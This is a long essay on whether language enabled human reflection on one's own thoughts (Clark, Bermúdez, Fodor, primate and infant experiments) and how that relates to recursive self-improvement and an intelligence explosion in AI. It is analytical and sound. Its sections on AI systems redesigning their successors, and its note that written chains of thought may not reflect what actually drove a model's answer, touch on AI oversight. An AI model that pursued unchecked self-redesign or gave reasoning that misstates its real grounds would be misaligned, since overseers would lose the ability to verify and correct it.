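# Language, Thinking about Thinking, and the Intelligence Explosion

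## What are the two claims, and what would link them?

People can think about their own thinking. They notice their own bad arguments, ask why they believe something, or decide to study in a different way. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where this ability comes from. One view is that it comes largely from language. In *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (2006), the philosopher Andy Clark proposed that putting a thought into words turns it into an object that the thinker can examine like any other.

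A separate claim, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers on AI now use the term for a rapid rise in machine ability driven by recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to a system makes it, or its successor, better at making further improvements.

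In both claims, a thinker comes to understand its own workings and improves them, and the improved thinker then repeats the process. The claims look alike partly because "thinking about thinking" and "self-improvement" can each mean several different things.

### Three things called thinking about thinking

Metacognition is the monitoring or controlling of one's own thinking. Someone sitting an exam uses it when they feel unsure about the date of a treaty and move on to another question. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes a mechanism in which the brain picks up cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind and how many rival answers come with it. These cues produce a feeling of confidence or doubt, which guides the choice. The exam candidate doesn't need a concept of knowledge or belief to decide to move on.

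Metarepresentation requires more. A woman is about to tell a visitor that the museum shuts at six when she realizes she believes this only because of a sign she saw years ago. She is now judging a belief rather than the museum. To do this, she has to represent a thought as a thought and have some idea of what counts as good support for one.

The two are easy to confuse because adults tend to do both at once. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, discusses memory tests that the subject may decline. A human subject might explain afterwards that she took the test when she could recall what had been on the screen and opted out when she could not, which is a report about her own memory. But her choice could have followed a rule about the screen: take the test if an image of what was there comes to mind, and otherwise decline. Young children can do one without the other. In an experiment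 that Proust reports, three-and-a-half-year-olds learned pairs of animals and objects, picked the partner of each from four options, and then rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered than for pairs they had not, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

Some developmental psychologists reserve the word "metacognition" for knowing what one knows, which makes it metarepresentation by definition. Proust reasonably objects that experiments, not a definition, should decide whether the two are the same. Her earlier article *Metacognition and metarepresentation* points out that only metarepresentations can stack without limit (a thought about a thought about a thought) and combine freely in inference with everything else a person believes. This difference matters for the rest of the argument,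 because a person can sense from a feeling of doubt that something is wrong but needs to represent the belief to analyze it.

People can also deliberately change how they think. For example, a student who realises that she remembers nothing from rereading her notes might start covering the page and testing herself. Clark groups together self-evaluation, self-criticism, self-improvement, and working out the conditions under which one thinks best and trying to bring them about. These do not always occur together, though, since many people know that they jump to conclusions but keep doing it.

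Clark suggests that thinking about thinking may depend on language for its existence. This suggestion concerns the explicit kind, so it covers the woman with the museum and the student with her notes, but not the exam candidate's shaky feeling.

### What a language model is

The machines at issue today are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict how text continues. Given a passage from a book, a web page or a piece of source code, the network scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights so that the actual next token scores higher. Developers then train the network on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts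 that pass some check. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of routes from human-level to superhuman AI, these later stages have begun to use as much computing as the original text prediction, or more. When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights.

In use, the model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves performance on problems with many steps. However, the written steps do not always reflect what determined the answer (Sunehag, 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). Developers also wrap models in a scaffold, which is code that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A model is an agent when its scaffold lets it act, see the result and act again.

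### Four things called self-improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 recent papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found many terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) that grouped together projects of quite different ambition. Because a model that fixes an error in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own code both count as "self-improving", we need to separate four things.

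| What gets better | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | She rewrites a clumsy letter | The model revises a draft; its weights stay the same |
| A skill | She writes better letters after years of practice | The model trains on its own successful solutions and keeps the new weights |
| A method of improving | She finds a way of practising that teaches her faster | The system improves the procedure that sets its training problems or judges its attempts |
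| A successor | She trains an apprentice who outdoes her | The system designs and trains the next model |

A better answer disappears when the conversation ends, unless something stores it. That alone rules it out as recursive under the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), which requires the system to keep its changes and use the changed version to improve further. A better skill lasts, but it may not make the system learn any faster. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to improve its method of improving repeatedly. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a system that "gets better at getting better". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the same idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted growth in the capacity to improve and not just in performance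 at tasks.

Repetition is not enough either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and that someone applies to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the next 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is no further gain. Buying more memory also fails his test, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, though inventing a faster kind of memory would pass.

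A better successor counts only if it is better at making improvements. If a chess program somehow designed a successor whose only added strength was at chess, the chain of improvements would stop there.

Sunehag turns this into an exact test. Take an improvement of a given size, measured against the system that makes it, and let *w* be the least work that a system needs to achieve it. A system that helps to produce its successor shows "positive recursive gain" if

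*w*(successor) < *w*(producer),

or if the successor can achieve a larger improvement with the same work and information. Suppose a system needs 1,000 hours of computing to build a version 10 per cent better than itself. If the new version can make its own 10 per cent improvement in 800 hours, it passes. If it needs 1,200, it is a better system and a worse improver of itself. Recursive self-improvement, on this account, is a chain of such gains across several generations.

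Other definitions differ in how much autonomy they require. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the loop to include a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and automated tests, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory full of people could meet Sunehag's test without meeting Anthropic's, while a machine that built its successor unaided, but needed steadily more resources for ever smaller gains, would meet only Anthropic's.

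None of these definitions guarantees an explosion, except perhaps Yampolskiy's, which describes a true case as one that escapes diminishing returns. It seems better to define the process without assuming its outcome, as *From AGI to ASI* does. In that paper, the process might accelerate without limit for a time, taper out quickly, or do anything in between.

### The linking argument

With those terms in hand, an argument from human reflection to machine improvement can run as follows.

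1. Language made human thoughts open to inspection.
2. Inspection allowed people to improve their thinking deliberately.
3. Those improvements compounded across generations.
4. Machines can inspect and alter far more of themselves than humans can.
5. So improvements in machines could compound faster than human ones did.

This is a reconstruction that combines points different writers made for their own purposes. Most of the human part comes from Clark. He calls language a "niche", a structure people build that makes thinking easier, and he thinks its great virtue is that it lets them build an open-ended series of further niches, including training regimes. *From AGI to ASI* makes the comparison with machines, observing that AI systems have rapid and fine-grained access to their own design.

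Each step needs a different kind of evidence. To find out whether language let people inspect their thoughts, researchers can study animals, infants and people with little language. If an adult who has lost most of his grammar to a stroke can still judge that a belief is false, then he does not need grammar to make that judgment, though language may have helped him develop the ability in childhood. To test whether inspection improves thinking, experimenters can ask one group to put its reasoning into words, leave another group alone, and then give both groups problems to solve. The problems should be new to both groups, because reflection might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

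The claim that human improvements compounded is harder to test, because "compound" can mean two different patterns. Sunehag illustrates one of them with the task of reporting whether a growing string of noughts and ones contains an odd number of ones. A machine that starts afresh each time takes *n* + 1 steps for a string of *n* digits. A machine that keeps its last answer and its place takes two steps per new digit, so 100 rounds take 200 steps instead of 5,150. But the hundredth round still takes as many steps as the tenth. Knowledge can accumulate in the same way, with each generation getting further than its ancestors could, without anyone becoming more efficient at making the next advance.

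The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI, goes further and denies that human progress has been recursive at all, because people still have the same brains as fifty thousand years ago. That seems too strong, since controlled experiments improved the method of improving without changing anyone's brain. But the objection does raise a more precise historical question about whether comparable advances came to need less work. Sunehag cites economists who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up under those conditions if enough people and tools are added, so faster progress does not by itself show that improvement has been recursive.

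A machine's access to its own workings does not guarantee that it understands them. A program can copy every weight in a model without identifying what any of them does. The useful tests are whether models report their own internal states accurately, and whether the changes they propose to their own code or training pass an independent check. That check may well matter more than the access. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where a formal verifier, such as a proof checker, judges the result, and weakest where the system judges itself.

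Testing the conclusion that improvements compound faster requires measuring how much work each successive AI system needs to make a comparable next improvement, with computing hardware and human labour held fixed. More access would not help much if improvements became harder to find faster than access made them easier to find, or if every idea had to wait for a long experiment.

*From AGI to ASI* compares routes of machine improvement with the ways human ability grew: genetic change, which alters the design of the thinker; culture, which passes on knowledge and tools; and cooperation, which lets people specialise. Recent human gains came mostly through culture and cooperation, and language contributed through culture. Machines' special advantage is that they can alter their own design, which humans have barely done. So the argument uses human culture as its precedent, but its reason for expecting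 machines to improve faster is largely that they can redesign themselves. A closer parallel to human culture is the proofs, programs and worked reasoning that today's models write and later models train on, though access to its own weights helps a model little when it improves this way.

### Either claim could be true alone

Even if Clark is right that nobody would have examined a belief without words, machine improvement could still slow to a stop. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program does so because each round leaves fewer improvements to find than the one before.

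Suppose instead that Clark is wrong and that people could reflect on their beliefs before they could speak. Machines might still improve machines very quickly, because the process needs a way to propose changes and a way to check them, and neither has to involve reflection. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by training on games against itself, without using language or thinking about its own thoughts. Its learning procedure stayed fixed, so it improved a skill but was not recursive in Sunehag's sense. *From AGI to ASI* makes the general point in a footnote, which describes the "self" in recursive self-improvement as purely structural, with no further philosophical meaning.

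At most, then, the language claim provides a precedent for the machine claim, one known case in which a thinker gained access to its own thinking and its abilities grew for a long time afterwards. Forecasters could use a precedent, since *From AGI to ASI* finds no historical case to which they could fit a model of recursive improvement. The strength of this one depends first on whether words did give people access to their own thinking.

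## How could putting thoughts into words let us think about them?

Clark's answer starts from the fact that people can see and hear words. In *Magic words*, a chapter from 1998, he grouped words with compasses, maps and slide rules, tools that carry out part of a calculation or make it easier. A slide rule turns multiplication into lining up marks by eye and hand. Clark thinks a sentence does something similar for reflection, because people were already good at paying attention to objects they can see and hear.

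### From a thought to a sentence to a second thought

Without words, it is hard to keep a thought from changing. Clark thinks the brain works roughly like an artificial neural network, in which memories overlap and context affects what is recalled. In *Word, Niche and Super-Niche* (2005), he says this is usually useful, since learning something new automatically updates similar memories. But careful reasoning requires returning to the same idea several times, which is hard if the idea changes whenever the context does.

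Suppose a woman planning a trip says, "We should drive, because the train is always late." The sentence will be the same tomorrow, whatever mood she is in. She can repeat it or write it down, and her husband can repeat it back to her.

She was thinking about trains when she said this, and she didn't need any opinion about her own thinking to say it. Clark stresses this point, and his account depends on it. If people had to reflect on a thought before putting it into words, nobody could ever start, because on his account they can't reflect on a thought until they have put it into words.

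She can now attend to the sentence as she would to a bruise on an apple. She hears the word "always", remembers two trains last month that ran on time, and realises that her reason is weaker than she thought.

As Wheeler (2004) explains in *Is Language the Ultimate Artefact?*, Clark thinks words are steadier than other mental contents because people also use them to talk to each other. A word that works between two people has to mean roughly the same thing in different situations, survive the change from sound to print, and be fairly easy to learn.

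This account has a gap, because the woman could attend to her sentence and notice only its length or punctuation. To doubt it as a reason, she has to represent it as a belief, and the words alone don't obviously give her the concepts of belief and evidence. Clark mentions a proposal by the psychologists Jill and Peter de Villiers that grammar helps provide these concepts. A sentence such as "Anna thinks that the shop is shut" places one sentence inside another, so a speaker can state what Anna believes without claiming that it's true. If the proposal is wrong, Clark needs another source for the concepts.

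### What people can do with a thought they can inspect

The abilities that Clark traces to this process range from judging one's own performance to arranging the conditions under which one thinks best. He illustrates several of them with a chess player, adapting a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. After she loses several games, she or someone else notices that she keeps bringing her queen out early. She never decided to play this way, and the habit emerged from many smaller habits about other things. Once it has been put into words, "don't get your queen out early" comes to mind whenever she reaches for the piece in her next games. After enough practice, she plays differently and can forget the sentence.

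The same method works on habits of thought. Someone who has made a painful decision can resolve not to reopen it, and remind himself of this whenever he feels tempted. Clark, in *Supersizing the mind* (2008), adds the example of a person who learns that her first impressions are unreliable in certain situations and takes more care in them. He concedes in the 2005 article that this kind of attention can backfire, because people can ruin a performance by dwelling on their shortcomings.

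Clark's larger claim is that people use these abilities to change their surroundings in ways that help them think. He is extending the biological idea of "niche construction", in which an animal changes its environment, as a beaver does when it builds a dam, and its descendants inherit the changed environment. An expert bartender lines up differently shaped glasses in the order of the drinks requested, so that she can see what comes next instead of having to remember it. Clark also describes a computer simulation by Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst in which simulated sailors passed tide tables down from one generation to the next. Later generations learned to solve problems that earlier ones could not, with no genetic change.

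Language also lets people design such niches on purpose. They plan schools, write textbooks, devise training programmes, and train teachers to get better at helping others use their tools. "We build better tools to think with", he writes, "and use these very tools to discover still better tools". This is the closest he comes to describing recursive self-improvement, though he doesn't measure it.

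### Or do words only switch on an inner code?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave words a much smaller role. He held that people think in an inner code, Mentalese, and that understanding an English sentence means pairing it with a sentence of Mentalese. They can then think with the Mentalese sentence and no longer need the English one.

He had an argument for this, which Wheeler summarises. A child who learns a word has to guess what it means and test the guess. She must express the guess in some language-like system she already has. If she had learned that system too, she would have needed an earlier one to learn it in, and so on, so at least one such system must be innate.

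Clark (2006), in *Material Symbols*, compares words to a spade. When he digs his garden, the digging depends on both his body and the spade, and his body doesn't contain a copy of what the spade does. Similarly, he thinks a word sets off activity in the brain but also remains part of the thinking, as a sound or shape or as a mental image of either. He adds that understanding can't always consist of translation into a further code, since understanding that code would require yet another.

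If Fodor is right, someone who has understood a fact has it in Mentalese, so the language she learned it in shouldn't matter. Once she has understood a problem, she should also be able to work on it just as well without words. If Clark is right, some thinking should slow down when the language changes, or fail when something else occupies the speech system. He also expects a symbol to help even a creature that has no language, just by being a simple thing to look at.

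### Chimpanzees with numerals and tokens

Sheba, an adult chimpanzee, had learned to use numerals. In a 1996 experiment by Sarah Boysen and colleagues, she sat with another chimpanzee in front of two plates of treats, and whichever plate she pointed to went to the other animal. She would have got more by pointing to the smaller pile, but she kept pointing to the larger one, and Clark says that she visibly hated the result. When the experimenters covered the treats with lids that showed only a numeral for the amount underneath, Sheba pointed to the smaller number and got more treats.

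The experimenters think that a numeral looks almost nothing like food, so it doesn't trigger the automatic reach for the bigger pile. This seems plausible, and it shows that a symbol can give an animal some control over its impulses. But Sheba may never have thought about her impulse, and the experimenters supplied the lids. Fodor could also say that the numeral activated an inner representation of quantity without the greed. Clark himself allows that it may have done this as well.

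His favourite example is about sameness. In *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) worked with animals that had no language training but had learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. A red triangle might go with two cups, and a blue circle with a cup and a shoe. In the harder test, an animal shown two identical objects had to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, and an animal shown two different objects had to choose another mismatched pair. The sample and the choices had no objects in common, so the animal had to match the relation.

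The token-trained chimpanzees did as well as a language-trained one. We can only infer how they did it. Clark follows the researchers in suggesting that each pair reminded the chimpanzee of its token, so it only had to see that one remembered triangle matched another. This would have made a hard, abstract comparison easy. Christie and Gentner (2014) point out that chimpanzees have passed in as few as 32 trials, but only after training with symbols.

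Later work by Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson, who had also worked on the chimpanzee study, suggests that an animal can compare relations without a symbol, contrary to what the earlier results seemed to show. They gave the task to 29 baboons. Two shapes appeared on a screen, either identical or different, and when the baboon touched the screen, two new pairs replaced them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* calls their findings "an incontrovertible yes" to the question of whether animals can see such analogies without language.

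"Incontrovertible" is too strong. Flemming calls the evidence for true analogy in monkeys "sparse and debated" in *An Analogical Paradox for Nonhuman Primates*, and Christie and Gentner still described monkeys in general as unable to pass the test. Passing also may not show that a baboon represents sameness as a relation. Two identical shapes look more uniform than two different ones, so the baboon might just learn to match pairs by how uniform they look.

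If the baboons did match relations, Clark can no longer say that tokens are necessary for this kind of thinking, though he can still say that they make it much easier. Thompson and colleagues had already narrowed the claim by crediting their chimpanzees' success to experience with tokens and "not language per se". A chimpanzee that compares two cups with two shoes is thinking about cups and shoes, not about a thought. The experiment gives Clark a model of how a label could make something complicated easy to inspect, but he has to argue separately that sentences do this for beliefs.

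### Corners and sums

An experiment on finding a hidden toy is harder for Fodor to explain. Clark reports that Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson showed infants where a toy was in a rectangular room and then spun them around until they lost their bearings. The room's shape narrowed the hiding place to two corners, and only the colour of a wall distinguished them. Infants who couldn't yet talk used the shape alone and searched the two corners at random, although they could detect colours. Older children and adults combined the cues. Among the children, the use of phrases that joined place and colour, such as "to the right of the long green wall", predicted success, but intelligence and stage of development did not.

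The researchers then gave the problem to people who were doing a second task at the same time. Those who had to repeat speech they heard through headphones could no longer combine the cues. Others had to copy a rhythm with their hands, which put at least as much load on working memory, and they did as well as before. So adults seem to have been using their speech system to find the toy. Carruthers thinks that a sentence combines information that would otherwise stay in separate parts of the mind. Clark's simpler explanation is that words help people attend to a combination of features, which doesn't require the mind to be divided in that way.

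An arithmetic experiment tests Fodor's view more directly. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues trained Russian-English bilinguals on sums in one of their languages and tested them in both. Some questions needed an exact answer and others only a rough one. In Clark's simplified example, the question is "four plus five", and the options are nine and seven for the exact version and eight and three for the rough version. People answered the exact questions much faster in the language they had trained in, but the language made no difference on the rough ones.

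Dehaene's team also described a patient with severe damage to the left half of the brain who could not tell whether two plus two was three or four, but reliably chose either answer over nine. In brain scans of healthy people, exact sums activated speech-related areas on the left, while rough sums activated spatial areas on both sides.

Clark concludes that the thought of an exact number is a hybrid, combining a number word with a rough sense of quantity. Hardly anyone can picture 98 things as distinct from 97. But people know that the word "ninety-eight" names one particular quantity, which numbers come just before and after it, and roughly where it falls on a line from small to large. He suspects that the thought of 98 may consist only of this knowledge, with no separate inner symbol that the word activates.

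In a 1998 review that Clark quotes, Fodor said he wouldn't be surprised if people did some arithmetic by running memorised procedures on public symbols, as when a child mutters "carry the two". Fodor thought nothing important followed from this, while Clark thinks a great deal does. They disagree because they have different views of what the brain is like before it acquires language. If it already has a full inner language, as Fodor thinks, a few borrowed words add little, but if it mostly recognises and completes patterns, as Clark thinks, words give it a kind of structure it lacked.

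I don't think the bilingual result settles this, because anyone who learned multiplication tables by chanting them has stored the answers in the words of one language.

The people in the experiment may have done the same, and they could still have another way of representing exact quantities. The toy experiment is stronger evidence, because the thinking in it failed when the words became unavailable.

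### Talking to oneself

Most reflection happens silently, so Clark also has to explain how words work when nobody says them aloud. He draws on three earlier thinkers.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that inner speech develops from outer speech. A child first hears instructions from other people, then gives them to herself aloud, and later gives them silently. Clark calls his view "broadly Vygotskian" and gives the example of the rule for crossing a British road: look right, look left, look right again. He thinks experts instruct themselves too, using short reminders to steer skills they mastered long ago.

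Clark reports a small simulation by Robert Clowes and Anthony Morse that shows how repeating a word could help even a very simple system. They evolved artificial agents to move shapes up, down, left or right on command. Agents that only heard the command never learned all four tasks, because getting better at one made them worse at another. Agents with a loop that fed the command word back in as they worked learned at least three tasks and often all four. The best agents could switch the loop on and off, and they needed the fewest generations to evolve. None of the agents reflected on anything, so the simulation supports only Clark's claims about self-direction.

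Dennett thinks there are only competing processes in the head, with no inner author who has finished thoughts and chooses words for them. On his account, a word that comes up more or less at random can help to start a thought, which people who write to find out what they think will recognise. This complicates Clark's story, because the sentence a person inspects may not be a copy of a thought she already had. Dennett and Clark also disagree about what language does to the brain. Dennett thinks that learning it reprograms the brain to work step by step, whereas Clark thinks the brain goes on completing patterns but has better things to work with. Lupyan and Bergen, who develop a similar approach, are closer to Dennett here, since they hold that learning a language changes a person's concepts.

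The linguist Ray Jackendoff connects inner speech with consciousness. He suggests that when people say a sentence to themselves, they are aware of the sentence, though not normally of the abstract concept or step in an argument that it expresses. They can then attend to the concept through the sentence. In *Linguistic anchors in the sea of thought?*, Clark welcomes the idea but asks what makes public language uniquely suited to this role.

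### One route, or the only one?

That question applies to Clark as well. His argument requires something stable that a thinker can return to, and Wheeler doubts that only language can provide it. Fodor had noticed that an animal able to respond to one thing can usually respond to many related things, and he took this as a sign that its inner states are built from reusable parts. Such a system works only if each part contributes roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, so the parts must already be stable without public words. Wheeler supposes that rats and pigeons lack some further machinery needed to think about their thoughts, but he argues that a creature with this machinery could use it on inner states as well as on sentences.

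Drawings and other nonverbal aids outside the head can also keep a thought stable. Someone who sketches how a pulley works can look at the sketch and find the mistake in her understanding. Clark himself says that diagrams and gestures can be part of thinking, and he cites research in which people's gestures conflicted with their words and the conflict moved their reasoning forward.

Words aren't enough either. In a chapter of *The Complex Mind*, Clark says that exposure to language benefits "humans massively, simians somewhat, hamsters not at all", so the brain must already have something that lets it use words. That something may explain part of what his earlier papers credit to language.

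Wheeler thinks Clark could safely fall back on a weaker claim, that language happens to be how humans came to think about their thoughts, even if other creatures could do so in another way. The experiments with numerals, tokens, corners and sums fit this claim. They show words and symbols helping with self-control, comparison, search and arithmetic, but none of them required anyone to judge a belief. To defend the stronger claim, that such judgment is impossible without language, someone would have to explain why no image, diagram or inner code could take the place of a sentence. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has tried to explain this.

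## Is language necessary for thinking about thoughts?

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), Bermúdez accepts Clark's account but considers it incomplete, because it doesn't show that a creature needs language to examine its thoughts. He calls thinking about thoughts "intentional ascent" and thinking about words and sentences "semantic ascent". He claims that nobody can think about thoughts without being able to think about words.

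He accepts that animals and infants think, and much of the book describes how. The limit applies to consciously thinking about thoughts, such as asking whether the evidence supports a belief or working out what somebody else believes.

### The argument

Bermúdez published the most detailed version in 2018. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, list nine steps, which can be shortened to seven:

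1. To think about a thought in this way, a person must consciously hold it in mind.
2. So something she is conscious of must represent the thought.
3. That representation must be either language-like or image-like.
4. It must show how the thought is built from its parts.
5. Images don't show this, but sentences do.
6. Sentences in an inner code such as Fodor's Mentalese might show it, but nobody is conscious of them.
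7. So a person can think about a thought only when a sentence of a public language, such as English, expresses it.

The sentence is usually silent inner speech, though Bermúdez also allows speech, writing and mental pictures of writing.

Suppose someone hears this argument about a hidden shape: "If it is not a triangle, then it is not red. It is not red. So it is not a triangle." The conclusion doesn't follow, because a blue triangle would make both premises true. She can find the mistake by noticing that "it is not red" repeats the part of the rule after "then", when the argument needed the part after "if". This is easy to notice in sentences because the repeated part is a string of words. She might also picture a blue triangle, but to use it as a counterexample, she has to compare it with what the premises claim.

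In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, a set of replies to critics, Bermúdez (2026) explains what he means by structure with a more ordinary thought. Someone who thinks that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant must also be able to think other things about the church, and to apply "to the left of" to other objects. A sentence expressing this thought has separate words for these abilities, while a mental picture of the street shows the same scene without separating them.

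### The trouble with "not"

Bermúdez extends the limit to thoughts that don't seem to be about thoughts. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a chapter of the book, he distinguishes explicit intentional ascent, in which someone thinks directly about a thought, from implicit intentional ascent. He thinks the implicit kind is needed for thoughts involving "not", "or", "if" and "every", and for thoughts about the past, the future and possibility.

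His reason is that "the cat is not here" is true exactly when "the cat is here" is false. He holds that a person can use "not" only if she can think about how the truth of one thought depends on the truth of another. If that requires intentional ascent, it also requires language.

Animals can respond to the absence of things, so he credits them with a simpler "protonegation", which applies to a property instead of a whole statement. An ape could think of a bowl as empty without thinking that the statement "there is food in the bowl" is false. Similarly, a creature could believe of each tiger that it is dangerous without having the general belief that every tiger is dangerous.

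Butterfill (2004), in his *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, objected that Bermúdez states the step about "not" without arguing for it. If people use an ability to think about truth whenever they think that the cat is not here, Bermúdez has to explain how, since he admits that the thought isn't about truth in the way that it is about a cat. If they never use the ability, it is unclear why they would need it. This objection seems right, because someone can use "not" correctly without being able to say what makes a negative statement true, just as she can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar. But Bermúdez could give up the claim about "not" and keep his claim about judging beliefs.

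Butterfill's other objection applies to both. Bermúdez settles on public language by ruling out the alternatives, but he admits in the book that we have little idea what carries the thoughts of creatures without language, so he can hardly have ruled it out. Butterfill also asks why sentences used for communication should be the only thoughts people can inspect. The later emphasis on structure gives an answer, since sentences display the parts that a reasoner has to keep track of, but it doesn't show that everything a person can be conscious of is either language-like or image-like.

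Some people report thoughts that come with neither words nor images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues interviewed people about these "unsymbolized" thoughts, and Bernués and Jorba point out that the interviewees examined them in detail. But the interviewees were describing the thoughts aloud, which may have been what allowed them to examine them. Other people report no inner speech at all. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan found that these people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, except when they talked aloud. They otherwise seem to manage well, which is a problem for the view that reflection needs an inner voice, but Bermúdez's view allows them to reflect by speaking or writing.

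### Maps and inner codes

Bermúdez considered and rejected the idea that maps could replace sentences. He argued that to judge whether one map supports another, a person must first treat each map as a claim, and that the only way we know to do this is to put the claims into words.

Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2010), in *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, reply that inner speech has the same problem. It often comes in scraps such as "the meeting!", which someone has to interpret before they amount to a claim. Complete sentences also leave things out, such as the place in "it's raining". *Thought, language, and the argument from explicitness* argues more generally that natural language can't be the carrier of thought, because a carrier has to be explicit and natural language isn't. If words can still help people attend to their thoughts, Martínez-Manrique and Vicente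 see no reason why images can't. For example, a chairperson can tell a speaker that her time is up by saying "no time" or by pointing at a watch.

The watch example shows that a picture or gesture can bring a thought to mind. Checking an argument takes more, and words have an advantage there. A person can expand "the meeting!" into a full sentence and look at its parts, whereas adding detail to a map never produces a part that means "every" or "if". But not all arguments depend on such parts. In an example from Bernués and Jorba, Jan is taller than Júlia and Júlia is taller than Mia. Someone who pictures the three in order can see that Jan is taller than Mia. She might also see that no other arrangement fits, which comes close to judging that the conclusion follows.

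The philosopher Robert Lurz defended the inner code instead. He suggested that what a person attends to need not be what carries the thought. She might keep a belief in mind by attending to an image, while an unconscious sentence of Mentalese supplied the belief's structure.

In reply to a related proposal, Bermúdez argues that if the checking is conscious, the material being checked must be conscious too. This is plausible for the triangle argument, since someone who works through it step by step is aware that "not red" appears twice. But people often hear a bad argument and just feel that something is wrong with it. In such cases, the comparison could have happened unconsciously, in an inner code, with only the verdict reaching consciousness. Bermúdez excludes unconscious comparison from his subject, so his conclusion applies to less of human reasoning than it first appears to.

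### Superfluous or wrongly described?

The philosophy journal *Theoria* devoted its May 2026 issue to Bermúdez's work. The issue includes a critique in which Bernués and Jorba argue that he faces a dilemma about where the structure of a thought comes from.

Bermúdez had already granted, in answer to the point about scraps, that unconscious processes settle what an inner sentence means. If so, "supermarket!" should serve as well as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes". The extra words would be unnecessary, and perhaps all the words would be. Suppose instead that extra words help because they reveal more of the thought's structure. The most revealing version would then be a formula of logic, beginning with something like "for every *x*, if *x* has the property *y*". Hardly anyone talks to themselves like that, so his description of inner speech would be wrong.

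Bermúdez replies to the charge that the words are superfluous by saying that their meaning is settled before the person becomes aware of them, so she doesn't hear an ambiguous sentence and then consult a clearer version of it. He says he never claimed that inner speech removes ambiguity. In his view, it makes a thought available for further thought, which is different from making its meaning clear. He adds that fragments may be common in inner speech generally but probably play little part in thinking about thoughts.

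He gives three answers to the point about logical formulas. A sentence about a church and a restaurant shows all the structure his argument needs. Ordinary language can also express fine logical differences when people take care. For example, medieval logicians explained in Latin how "every farmer beats some donkey" could mean either that all the farmers beat the same donkey or that each beats a donkey, possibly a different one. Finally, even a person who needs a formula has to translate it from an ordinary sentence.

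These answers deal well with the formulas, but Bermúdez's answer about superfluous words is less complete. It explains what the sentence is for, but if unconscious processes can attach a definite meaning to a sentence, they might also attach one to an image. To rule this out, he has to rely again on the claim that only a sentence shows its parts. According to the issue's introduction, he has revised aspects of his earlier view, but he keeps the conclusion that conscious thinking about thoughts depends on language.

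### Reasoning while the voice is busy

Bernués and Jorba also cite experiments that interfere with inner speech. In 1981, Jonathan Evans and P. G. Brooks gave people arguments like the one about the triangle and asked whether the conclusions followed. Some participants had to count aloud repeatedly while they did this. They judged the arguments as well as the others did, and answered faster.

This is good evidence that people can check an argument without rehearsing it silently. It is weaker evidence against Bermúdez, because the experimenters gave participants the arguments as sentences, and he allows that people can use public sentences to think about thoughts.

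Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus avoided this problem by using silent cartoons. Adults repeated words they heard through headphones while they watched each story until it froze and then chose the more plausible of two endings. Some choices depended on what a character believed. Repeating words made the adults somewhat worse at the task overall, but it did not affect judgments about beliefs more than other judgments.

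Bermúdez's general reply to such evidence is that people and animals have simpler abilities that can look like intentional ascent. Viewers of the cartoons, for example, could have predicted what a character would do from what the character saw, without representing a belief as a belief. But if every success without words is attributed to these simpler abilities, no experiment could count against his view. He would have to name in advance a task that can be solved only by thinking about thoughts. He concedes that more work is needed on how to interpret the evidence.

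Bernués and Jorba's own everyday example is less of a problem for his view. Someone sees a light on in her flat, remembers that it is a city holiday and that schools close early, and concludes that her partner is home. She may well do this without words, but she is thinking about the light and the school, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether her conclusion follows from her beliefs.

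Bermúdez has therefore shown why sentences are especially good for checking reasoning, but he hasn't ruled out every other means. His argument also relies on introspection. He wrote that all the propositional thoughts we consciously introspect take the form of sentences, and Fodor answered that psychologists have found that much of what people believe about their own minds is false.

### Interpreting oneself

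Carruthers gives a reason to expect such mistakes. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people know their own thoughts largely in the way they know other people's, by interpreting evidence. Someone who sees a colleague check the clock and pick up his coat concludes that he wants to leave. She uses the same mental faculty to work out what she wants. She has more evidence in her own case, including her feelings, mental images and inner speech, but on this view she still has no direct access to her beliefs and decisions.

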